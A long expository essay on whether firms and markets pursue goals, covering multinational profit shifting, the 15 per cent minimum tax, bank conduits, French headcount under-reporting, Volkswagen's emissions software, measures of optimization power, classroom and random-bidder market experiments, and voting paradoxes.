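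### Profit shifting after the reforms of the 2010s

Journalists investigated Apple because its arrangements were extreme, but economists have also tried to measure how much profit all multinationals shift to tax havens. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman compare the profits of foreign-owned and local firms in each haven, relative to the wages they pay. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms made about 8 euros of profit for every euro of wages, while local firms made about 0.5. They treat the difference as shifted profit, so if a foreign subsidiary paid €10 million in wages and booked €80 million in profit, they would count €75 million as shifted into Ireland. Their estimate for all havens was $616 billion, or 36 per cent of the profits that multinationals booked outside their home countries.

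Governments then tried to close several routes at once. From 2016, many countries adopted a package of measures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The package tightened enforcement of the rule that companies must price internal transactions as if dealing with outsiders. The US tax law of 2017 added measures against profit shifting and cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2025) points out that the cut also narrowed the gap between American and foreign rates.

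In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, Gidron, Wier and Zucman apply the same method to later years and estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34 per cent of their foreign profits. The share had been rising by about 0.7 percentage points a year for decades and would have passed 40 per cent at that rate, so the reforms may have had some effect.

American firms account for the whole decline. They shifted more than 50 per cent of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2023, while the share for all other firms rose from 27 to 31 per cent. This fits a goal of saving tax fairly well. After 2017, moving a dollar of profit from the United States to a country with no corporate tax saved at most 21 cents of federal tax instead of 35, so firms that wanted to save tax had less reason to move it. The US rate cut did not apply to the home profits of firms based elsewhere,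 and their shifting grew despite tighter enforcement.

These totals cannot show whether any particular firm replaced a blocked route. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Sebastián Bustos, Dina Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) gives a closer view by examining firms in Chile after the country introduced standard rules against profit shifting. The study found no significant increase in tax payments among affected firms compared with others. Tax advisers reported a large increase in business and described a common way around the rules, which the researchers then found in the tax data. Gidron and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that stricter enforcement seems mainly to have created more work for tax professionals.

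Economists dispute the size of the global figures. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued in a 2020 paper that some American statistics count the same income twice when one foreign subsidiary owns another, which exaggerates the profits in havens. Tørsløv and colleagues answer that this problem does not affect their sources, which are national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms.

The comparison with local firms is also open to doubt, because an American drug company would probably earn more per euro of wages than an Irish bakery wherever it operated. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in industry, capital and research spending could not explain the gap. They also found $649 billion of unusually large interest, royalty and fee payments into havens, close to the $616 billion of excess profit. An error in the method would probably affect 2015 and 2023 alike, so the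 trend is more reliable than the level. But a fall of two percentage points is small, and the share had been only 31 per cent from 2020 to 2022. The evidence that multinationals as a group pursue lower taxes is moderate.

### The 15 per cent minimum tax

A minimum tax should make shifting profits to havens less useful, whichever scheme a firm adopts. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate, and the first countries began to apply this in 2024. If a group earns €100 million in a haven and pays 5 per cent there, it owes a further €10 million. The haven can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise the parent company's country collects it or, failing that, other countries where the group operates.

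American multinationals are exempt from much of the minimum tax for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The new agreement frees US-based groups from top-up taxes collected by the parent's country or by third countries, but not from domestic top-up taxes, according to EY (2026). The United States was the only country whose groups qualified when Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) appeared. An OECD official cited in Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says 'Side-by-Side' Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026) said that some countries might need up to a year to put the exemption into their own law. The minimum tax otherwise remains in force in late 2026, and some legislatures may have enacted the exemption only recently.

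There is little evidence yet of how firms have responded to the tax. The estimates of profit shifting end in 2023, the year before the tax began, and companies' first returns under it were not due until mid-2026. Gidron and colleagues suggest that profit shifting may have dipped in 2021 and 2022 because firms anticipated the tax, but it rebounded in 2023, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

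Firms can also respond to a closed route by getting it reopened. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that multinationals had vigorously opposed the global minimum tax and that the Trump administration demanded the exemption for US business. This is evidence that the companies that lobbied had a goal, though the government had its own reasons to protect American tax law from foreign interference. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges consider the result better than abandoning the tax.

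### Banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Before the financial crisis, the rules typically required $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary business loans. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, show how banks kept the risk of such assets while holding far less capital.

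A bank would set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy loans and securities that matured in three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt, usually of 30 days or less, and the bank promised to repay the investors if the conduit could not. If the promise covered defaults on the conduit's assets, regulators required as much capital as for assets on the bank's own books. If it covered only a shortage of cash, they required no capital until 2004, and then a tenth of the usual amount, or $0.8 million in the example. So banks promised to cover only cash shortages, but defined default so narrowly that investors would almost always be repaid before the assets counted as in default.

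These conduits grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Citigroup's alone held $93 billion of assets, slightly more than the bank's regulatory capital. When the market collapsed, investors lost very little, but Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion.

Growth in profitable lending could explain the size of the conduits, but not where and when banks used them. Banks based in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the capital saving, sponsored no conduits. Conduit growth stalled in 2001, when American authorities began to consider tougher rules, and resumed after they decided in 2004 to keep most of the saving. Banks with less capital relative to their assets used more of the capital-saving promises, but not more of the other kinds. This is good evidence that banks wanted to hold less capital, but it is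 only moderate by the closed-route criterion, because Acharya and colleagues do not show what banks did instead when the conduits were in doubt.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, including a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Mass dismissals also become more expensive. In tax records from 1995 to 2007, far more firms had 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would, and that they reduce French output by 3.4 per cent when wages cannot fall freely.

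Some French firms appear to avoid the duties that begin at 50 employees by under-reporting their workforce rather than by staying small. Tax records, which rely on the number the employer reports, show a spike in firms with 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records instead, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent when the true number reached 50. Reports are inaccurate at every size, but the jump suggests that some of the under-reporting is deliberate. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the reported number reached 50, but hardly changed when the true number did.

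Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and found a weaker jump. They argue that their cost estimate still holds, because it comes mostly from firms of every size above 50 employees being rarer than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. But the estimate assumes that firms carry out the duties that begin at 50, and many apparently do not. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-report their headcount grow about as fast as others.

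Firms respond to the rule under both explanations, so the evidence of a goal is moderate. Evidence from an actual closure would be more informative. If inspectors started counting employees from the payroll, firms that wanted to avoid the duties might hire temporary workers or split in two, while firms that had only been careless with the tax form would set up a works council.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

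Volkswagen also designed its diesel cars to pass the emissions test that officials used. New American standards limited a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams per mile. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that supervisors had realized they could not design a diesel engine that both met the standard and attracted enough American buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognized an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

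On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States. When researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions on the road in 2014, the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

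This is strong evidence because, after the standard closed the old way of selling cheap diesel cars, people in the company found a completely different way to keep selling them. They also defended the new method when outsiders came close to discovering it, which leftover software would not explain. After the software route closed too, Volkswagen stopped selling diesel cars in America and invested heavily in electric ones, so diesel was probably only a means to its lasting goal of selling cars.

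### Savings that firms leave unclaimed

These cases became known because the firms had done something unusual. Firms that pay tax they could have avoided do not attract journalists or prosecutors, so researchers have to search for them to make the test fair.

*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Eric Zwick, 2021) examined whether American companies claimed tax refunds they were eligible for. At the time, a company that made a loss could use it to claim back tax it had paid on earlier profits. In 1.2 million observations from corporate tax returns, only 37 per cent of eligible firms claimed the refund. Firms that don't claim can usually set the loss against future profits, but they have to wait, and a struggling firm may never return to profit. Zwick found that a simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain why so few claimed.

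The refund is a very favourable case for finding that firms try to pay less tax, because it was legal, was open to any qualifying firm and required no offshore subsidiary. However, most of the firms in Zwick's data were small, and they may resemble the small Texas electricity firms that bid badly in an auction where they had little at stake.

Large firms also vary widely in the tax they pay. In *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2008), Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew studied about 2,000 American companies over ten years in which the federal rate was 35 per cent. The average company paid about 30 per cent of its profits, but about a quarter paid 20 per cent or less. Firms differ partly because some have more ways to avoid tax. A software company can assign its copyrights to a subsidiary in Ireland, while a supermarket can't move its shops there. So a high tax rate alone doesn't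 show that a firm has failed the test, and an analyst would have to know which savings it passed up.

Firms may also have good reasons to pass up a saving. In 2012, after newspapers reported how little corporation tax Starbucks had paid in Britain, customers threatened a boycott and the company promised to pay £20 million over two years whether or not it made a profit. A firm that seeks profit would do this if it expected to lose more than that from angry customers. The episode is therefore evidence that Starbucks doesn't always minimize tax, but it is consistent with the company maximizing profit. Reputation is a poor explanation for the unclaimed refunds, though, because customers don't boycott small firms for claiming refunds.

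### The firm, its managers or its advisers

When someone is clearly pursuing lower taxes, it could be the firm itself, executives who earn more when reported profits rise, or law and accounting firms that sell the same scheme to many clients. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| Whose goal it is | A new executive arrives | The firm changes adviser | Only the managers' pay scheme changes |
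|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | Tax avoidance continues | The firm finds or keeps a comparable scheme | Little changes |
| Its managers' | Tax avoidance changes with the person | The managers find or keep a comparable scheme | Tax avoidance changes |
| Its advisers' | Tax avoidance continues | The scheme ends, or the new adviser's product replaces it | Little changes |

*The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew, 2010) tests the first column by tracking 908 executives who moved between companies. Firms' effective tax rates differed by about 11 per cent between executives in the top and bottom quarters, and the firms' characteristics could not explain the difference. Few top executives are tax experts, but the researchers suggest in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that they may influence tax rates by setting the "tone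 at the top".

The finding has two weaknesses. A board that wants lower taxes may hire an executive known for reducing them, so the tax rate would change with the executive even though the goal was the board's. The statistical method may also find effects where there are none. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated an influential study that used the method to link managers to their firms' debt and research spending. When they then assigned managers to firms at random, the results were generally about as strong as with the real data. They did not test tax rates, so this doesn't refute Dyreng and colleagues, but the 11 per cent figure needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

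Apple's record points the other way. Its Irish arrangement lasted from 1991 to 2014 under five chief executives, so it did not depend on any one of them. Until 2013, Apple could have kept it out of routine. The search that followed is better evidence of a goal at company level, though it happened under only one chief executive, and the people who ran it may have been motivated by their own careers.

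Studies disagree about how managers' pay affects tax avoidance. Li, using employment records from LinkedIn, found that American companies whose managers had stronger incentives to avoid tax employed more people in their tax departments. Some of these incentives were also associated with higher tax fees to the firm's auditor. This suggests that managers put resources into avoiding tax when they gain from it. But *Corporate Tax Avoidance and High-Powered Incentives*, by Desai and Dharmapala, found that firms tended to shelter less income when they increased managers' incentive pay. They argue that complicated shelters also make it easier for managers to take money from the company without shareholders noticing, and that managers have less reason to do this when their pay depends on the share price, so they want fewer shelters. If that is right, some tax avoidance that appears to serve shareholders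 is partly a way for managers to take money from them.

The same doubt applies to the French firms. Askenazy and colleagues note that a works council takes away some of a manager's exclusive control over the company. A manager may therefore under-report the workforce even if a council would cost the firm nothing.

The evidence about advisers is the most direct, because some firms lose their adviser for reasons unrelated to tax. Zwick compared small firms before and after their tax preparer died or moved away. Firms whose new preparer was more sophisticated became more likely to claim the refund, although they were no more entitled to it than before. For these firms, at least part of the apparent pursuit of lower taxes comes from the preparer.

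Large firms rely on advisers too. Anchorage Daily News' *After a tax crackdown in Ireland, Apple found a new shelter* (2017) describes how big law firms guide clients through the gaps between countries' tax rules, and how Appleby's clients moved trademarks and patents into offshore companies. But the fact that firms share an adviser doesn't show that the adviser supplied their goal. Apple's lawyers approached Appleby with a list of requirements and compared several islands. In Chile, by contrast, firms seem to have responded to the new rules with a standard solution that many advisers knew, so a firm could have avoided the tax just by following advice.

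The exemption for American groups could help to show whether firms restructure to save tax or because their advisers sell them the idea. Since January 2026 an American group may gain by moving profits from a country with a domestic top-up tax to one without, although the United States taxes some foreign profits itself. A German group that did the same would owe the top-up tax in Germany instead. The same few accounting firms advise both American and German groups. If the American groups move their profits and the German ones do not, firms are responding to what they themselves can save. If all of one adviser's clients restructure in the same year, including those that save nothing by it, the adviser's sales explain the restructuring better than the firms' own goals do.

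## How much optimization a market performs

A market can reach outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance, and researchers can measure how unlikely they are. Nobody decides where a market's goods should end up, so there is no document like the questionnaire that showed what Apple's advisers were looking for when the company needed a new tax home.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

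optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

The result is in bits. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. The best scores 3 bits.

### Six traders and three goods

Six traders value a good at 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2. The traders at 8, 5 and 2 each own one, for a total value of 15, and nobody has any use for a second. There are 20 ways to choose which three traders hold the goods. Total value to the holders is highest, at 25, when the traders at 10, 8 and 7 have them. If the traders reach this allocation, their optimization power is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

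But mutually beneficial trades can reach only 14 of the 20 allocations, including the starting one. Each trade passes a good from someone who values it less to someone who values it more, at a price in between, so the goods could never end up with the traders at 5, 4 and 2, for example. Measured against those 14, the best allocation scores log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits.

A third baseline is what would happen if people traded at random. Suppose each person trades at most once, and every trade that benefits both sides is equally likely to come next. If the trader at 10 buys from the trader at 8, the market can no longer reach the best allocation. Random trading still ends at the best allocation 7 times in 18, so reaching it scores only 1.4 bits.

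If people can also resell, the score falls to zero. Whenever someone without a good values it more than someone who has one, the two can trade, so the traders always reach the best allocation eventually.

| Baseline | Chance of doing as well as the best allocation | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 allocations equally likely | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits |
| The 14 allocations that beneficial trades can reach, equally likely | 1 in 14 | 3.8 bits |
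| Random beneficial trades, one per person | 7 in 18 | 1.4 bits |
| Random beneficial trades with resale, until none is left | Certain | 0 bits |

The first figure compares trade with handing out the goods by lottery. The last two show how little choosing trades cleverly could add when people refuse every trade that would make them worse off.

### Why the score depends on the ranking and the baseline

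The traders' values are what they would pay, and a poor trader may offer little for something they badly need. If need runs exactly opposite to willingness to pay, ranking the 20 allocations by need reverses their order, so the allocation that scored 4.3 bits comes last and scores zero.

The score also doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best allocation, to the traders at 10, 8 and 5, scores 3.3 bits, and would score the same whether it was worth 24.9 or 22.1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines several attempts to account for the size of these differences. One is based on the share of the expected value above the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. For the six traders, the best allocation accounts for a tenth of that value, so it scores 3.3 bits on this measure.

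In this variant, though, the worst outcome affects the score even if it can never happen. If the list included a zero-probability fire that destroyed all three goods, the best allocation would score 3.8 bits. Another approach builds on John Wentworth's proof that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a certain kind of description. Its bits are simply units of utility, so a market's gains would score a hundred times higher if measured in cents rather than dollars. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does not find a measure that avoids such problems.

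Economists instead usually report a market's efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. The six traders could gain at most 10, by moving from 15 to 25. If they stop at the second-best allocation, they gain 8, so their efficiency is 80 per cent.

As its baseline, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the probability of each outcome by default instead of a simple count of outcomes. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was a quarter. A commenter on the article objects that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. This is true of markets, because without a market people might share the goods by lottery, queue for them or fight over them, and each of these defaults would give a different score.

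The score also depends on the market's size, as MEG does. Ten separate copies of the six-trader market would together score 43 bits if each reached its best allocation, even though their traders would be no more skilled. A score in bits is therefore useful for comparing different ways of running the same market, but not for ranking markets of different sizes, such as a stock exchange and a village fair.

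### Returning after a disturbance

Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the final outcome is. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead considers whether a system would still reach that outcome if something interfered. Flint proposed the concept of an optimizing system, whose basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which it reaches its target.

A ball in a valley meets the definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't either, because spilled water does not return to the bottle. The cap might still look like it performs a lot of optimization, since it keeps the water in a small part of the space it could occupy. A law that fixes the price of bread resembles the cap, because it can hold the price steady even if nothing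 would bring the price back once sellers started to ignore the law.

With resale, the six traders form an optimizing system whose basin includes all 20 allocations. If a thief moves a good from the trader at 10 to the trader at 2, the trader at 10 can buy it back. If each person may trade only once, the traders can get stuck in an allocation where those at 10, 7 and 4 hold the goods.

Flint suggests three further ways to describe such systems. Robustness is the number and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, as when a robot moves a vase. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require changing the genes in all its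 cells. A market is usually hard to retarget, like the tree, because its end point depends on the tastes and money of many people, though a single law can sometimes change it.

### Markets in the classroom

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the economist Vernon Smith tested whether real people's trading settles where theory predicts. Students received cards that made them buyers or sellers of an imaginary good. A buyer's card gave the most the buyer could pay, and a seller's card gave the least the seller could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, the students called out offers that everyone could hear and anyone could accept. Then the market reopened with the same cards.

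In theory, the price settles at equilibrium, where as many people want to buy as want to sell. For the six traders, this is any price between 5 and 7, at which the traders at 10 and 7 want to buy and those at 5 and 2 want to sell. In Smith's first test, the equilibrium price was $2.00, and the cards would have allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth. The typical distance of prices from equilibrium fell from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent. Prices approached the predicted equilibrium in eight of the ten tests.

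Yudkowsky suggests that it is useful to describe a system as optimizing when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. These markets fit that description well, because anyone who had seen all the cards could have forecast the price but not who would shout which offer.

In some tests, Smith handed out new cards to change demand partway through.

| Test | Change in demand | Equilibrium price before and after | Average price just before | Average price in the rounds after |
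|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rose | $3.125, then $3.45 | $3.12 | $3.68, $3.52 |
| 6 | Fell | $10.75, then $8.75 | $10.90 | $9.14 |
| 4 | Fell | $3.10 throughout | $3.32 | $3.25, $3.30, $3.29 |

Prices in test 5 overshot at first, and two sellers whose costs should have kept them out of the market sold anyway. By the second round, the price was much closer to its new equilibrium. In test 6, the class ended during the second round after the change, but the price had already moved most of the way to the new equilibrium.

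Test 4 was an exception. Every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, so selling at the equilibrium price would have earned them nothing, and they held out for about 20 cents more. Smith later repeated the design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade. By the third round, every trade was at $3.10. The original failure was therefore due more to the missing reward than to the market.

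Test 8 was the other exception. Smith had changed the rules so that only sellers could call out prices. Buyers who had overpaid in the first round refused later high offers, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the equilibrium of $2.25. When Smith let buyers make offers again, the average rose to $2.23 and then $2.29.

### Random bidders

These results leave open whether the auction's rules or the people in it produce the outcome. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this by replacing the people with programs that bid at random. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes their design. They ran five markets of 12 traders each, with business students and with two kinds of program. Both kinds picked random whole-number prices between 1 and 200 and remembered nothing. The unconstrained programs could trade at a loss, while the constrained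 ones never bid more than a good was worth to them or asked less than it cost them.

The students and the constrained programs achieved close to 99 per cent of the possible gains. The unconstrained programs achieved at most about 90 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that most of the auction's efficiency comes from the auction itself, and that traders need neither intelligence nor a desire for profit.

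The six traders help to show why random bidders can do so well. If each person could trade once and would accept a loss, all three goods would end up with the traders at 10, 7 and 4, achieving 60 per cent of the possible gain. Random trades that benefit both sides achieve 78 per cent on average. They lose the rest when someone whom the equilibrium price would have excluded, such as the buyer at 4, replaces someone who should have traded. Gode and Sunder's auction reduces these losses because buyers who value a good highly can bid more for it and so tend to trade first.

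If random bidders typically do about as well as the students, roughly half of all random runs would match or beat the students' result, so the students deserve credit for about 1 bit of optimization.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject Gode and Sunder's interpretation, partly because prices in the random markets do not settle. The standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for the constrained programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used recent offers to estimate which prices others would accept. So the people's outcome might represent only about 1 bit of optimization if outcomes are ranked by gains from trade, but it would represent far more if they are ranked by how steady the price is.

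Gjerstad and Shachat also object that Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a rule of the market, like a check that buyers can pay. An auctioneer doesn't know what a good is worth to each buyer, so enforcing the ban would mean asking them and confiscating any cash they had beyond that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constrained programs behave rationally, by accepting only trades that do not make them worse off.

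That seems right, and it means that Gode and Sunder did not show that markets work without profit-seeking. Their result is still surprising, because refusing to lose money takes very little intelligence, yet traders who do only this can produce an efficient allocation. A steady price, however, seems to require some learning. Sunder later drew a similar distinction in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), between market outcomes that are robust to traders' intelligence and outcomes that are sensitive to it.

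Trading rules also affect a market's efficiency. In Edward Chamberlin's experiment, published in 1948, people walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat note that prices were volatile and that the traders achieved only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith let everyone hear every offer, and prices converged. LiCalzi and colleagues found that even when bidders bid at random but refuse losses, efficiency depends on how often they draw new bids.

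But good rules do not guarantee a good result. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices consistently missed equilibrium when some traders had market power, whether or not they knew one another's values. Ladley describes a study in which random bidders became less efficient when they had to trade in several linked markets, as most real firms do. In laboratory markets for assets that people can hold and resell, prices often rise well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crash. Smith's classroom result is therefore good evidence about markets for goods that people buy to use, but not about stock markets.

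### Whether the market has a goal of its own

Smith pointed out that the equilibrium price minimizes the combined gain that buyers and sellers willing to trade at a given price would make if each of them could find a partner. For the six traders, this total is 13 at a price of 3, 10 at a price of 6 and 13 at a price of 9. It is lowest between 5 and 7, the equilibrium range.

One could therefore say that the market's goal is to minimize this total. The claim isn't trivial, since it predicts the price before anyone has traded. But none of the traders wants the total to be low, and the total depends entirely on what is written on their cards. When Smith changed the cards, the price moved to a new equilibrium and nothing pushed it back to the old one. By contrast, a central bank that lets inflation rise to 10 per cent still tries to bring it back to 2 per cent.

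The end point depends on the traders' wealth as well as their tastes. If the trader at 4 comes to value the good at 9, the goods should end up with the traders at 10, 9 and 8. If instead the trader at 10 loses a job and has only 3 to spend, the goods should go to the traders at 8, 7 and 5. The trader who lost the job wants the good as much as before but can no longer bid enough to get it.

A group's total choices also don't have to look like the choices of any single person. Suppose Anna and Ben each have 12 to spend. Anna buys six fish and spends the rest on bread, while Ben buys six loaves and spends the rest on fish.

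| Prices | Anna buys | Ben buys | Together they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread 1, fish 2 | 6 fish | 6 loaves, 3 fish | 6 loaves, 9 fish |
| Bread 2, fish 1 | 6 fish, 3 loaves | 6 loaves | 9 loaves, 6 fish |

Anna and Ben are each consistent, but together they buy more bread when it is more expensive. At each set of prices, they spend 24 on their combined basket, although the one they buy at the other prices would have cost 21. A single shopper who did this would have preferred the first basket to a cheaper second one, and then the second to a cheaper first one, which no fixed preference for more over less can explain.

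In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved, far more generally, that almost any pattern of total demand can come from consumers who each maximize a consistent utility function. The pattern need only depend on relative prices and keep total spending equal to total income. An economy may therefore have several equilibria, and prices may not settle at any of them. In Flint's terms, it may have several basins, or its prices may circle without settling.

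These results show only what is possible, and actual demand may be more regular. Researchers can also test more when they know individual incomes as well as total demand. But an analyst cannot assume that "the consumer" in an economic model has preferences just because every real consumer does.

In *Market Supply with Variable Participants*, an earlier version of their cement study, Chambers and Rehbeck (2019) note that if every firm maximizes profit at the same prices, the firms' total output looks like that of one profit-maximizing producer. This holds only while the same firms stay in business, since a bankrupt firm's technology is no longer part of the total. So an industry could pass the weak axiom of profit maximization (WAPM) without anyone coordinating it. Passing would show that its firms respond to prices as profit-seekers would, but not that the industry is an agent.

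### Optimizing without being an agent

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* accepts that even very simple systems with a basin of attraction optimize, and treats agents as a more interesting class among them. Flint likewise argues that a tree optimizes but is not a goal-directed agent, because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a stump without any part of it directing the growth.

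Changing the consequences of trade shows which kind of system a market is. Suppose the six traders' goods are noisy generators, and each one that runs does 9 worth of harm to the neighbours in lost sleep. Somebody who wanted the best total result for traders and neighbours would let only the trader who values a generator at 10 run one. But the neighbours do not take part in the market, so the traders reach the same allocation as before, in which the generators are worth a total of 25 to their owners and do 27 worth of harm to the neighbours.

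If the town council charges owners 9 for each generator they run, only the trader at 10 will run one. The council acts like an agent, because it learned about the noise and changed the rule to reduce it. The traders are agents too, since each adjusts to the charge. The market turns their adjustments into a new outcome, but it doesn't represent the noise or have an aim that the noise could frustrate. This supports Pettit's view of the bond market as a network of traders, even though such a network can optimize very well.

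## When voting makes a group contradict itself

A committee, court or parliament decides by a vote of its members, whereas a market has no procedure for making decisions. The result of voting should be coherent, meaning free from contradictory judgments, cyclic preferences and choices that waste resources by the chooser's own standard. A group can fail this test even if all its members would pass it.

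### A town that trades in a circle

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives the standard example. One voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

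Suppose a town owns plot C and a developer owns plots A, B and D. Plot D is like C but has no road access, so everyone prefers C to D. Three councillors rank the plots as follows.

| Councillor | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C | D |
| Omar | B | C | D | A |
| Lena | C | D | A | B |

The developer offers B in exchange for C, and Ruth and Omar vote to accept. The developer then offers A for B, and Ruth and Lena accept. The developer then offers D for A, and Omar and Lena accept. After three majority votes, the town has exchanged C for D, although all three councillors prefer C to D. The developer can now sell C back at a profit and start again.

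This works only if the councillors judge each offer in isolation. If Omar foresaw that accepting B would lead to D, he would join Lena in refusing the first swap. But councillors may not know what the next offer will be. The order of votes also matters when nobody is trading. If the councillors vote between two of the plots A, B and C, and then between the winner and the remaining plot, the remaining plot always wins.

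### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule can avoid the circle, but only at some other cost. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for any rule that turns the rankings of two or more voters into a group ranking of three or more options. In the usual modern version, the conditions are:

1. The rule works whatever consistent rankings the voters submit.
2. The group's ranking is always consistent too.
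3. If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
5. There is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs breaks condition 2. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, breaks condition 4, as Barbaro and Kurella illustrate. Suppose 60 voters rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, B wins with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40. If C withdraws, A beats B by 60 votes to 40, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

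### A court that accepts the reasons but not the verdict

Groups can also contradict themselves when they vote on connected questions. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) call this the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many*. In their best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

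| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. If the court announces all three majority views, it contradicts itself.

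The contradiction has the same structure as Condorcet's. Any two of the court's three majority views are compatible, but all three together are not. The same is true of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, credit List and Pettit with seeing that this kind of inconsistency, among three or more statements, underlies the paradox.

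List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. Suppose a group of at least two people must judge two unrelated statements and the statement that both are true. Their theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent and complete judgments the members hold. Complete means that they accept either each statement or its negation.
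- The group's own judgments are always consistent and complete.
- All members count equally.
- The group settles every statement by the same method, using only the members' judgments on that statement.

The last two conditions imply that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many members support it, and that the same rule applies to every statement. In the contract case, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must, by completeness, say that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction. The same argument works for a panel of four if two judges answer yes to both issues and two answer no to both, and there are similar cases for every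 larger panel.

### Ways out and what they cost

A court can stay consistent by voting only on the premises, here the contract and the breach, and deducing the verdict from them. But it then settles the verdict by a different method from the premises, and may find a defendant liable when most or even all of its judges disagree. For example, suppose liability also requires that the breach caused a loss, and each of three judges denies a different requirement. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the court orders the defendant to pay although no judge thinks the defendant should.

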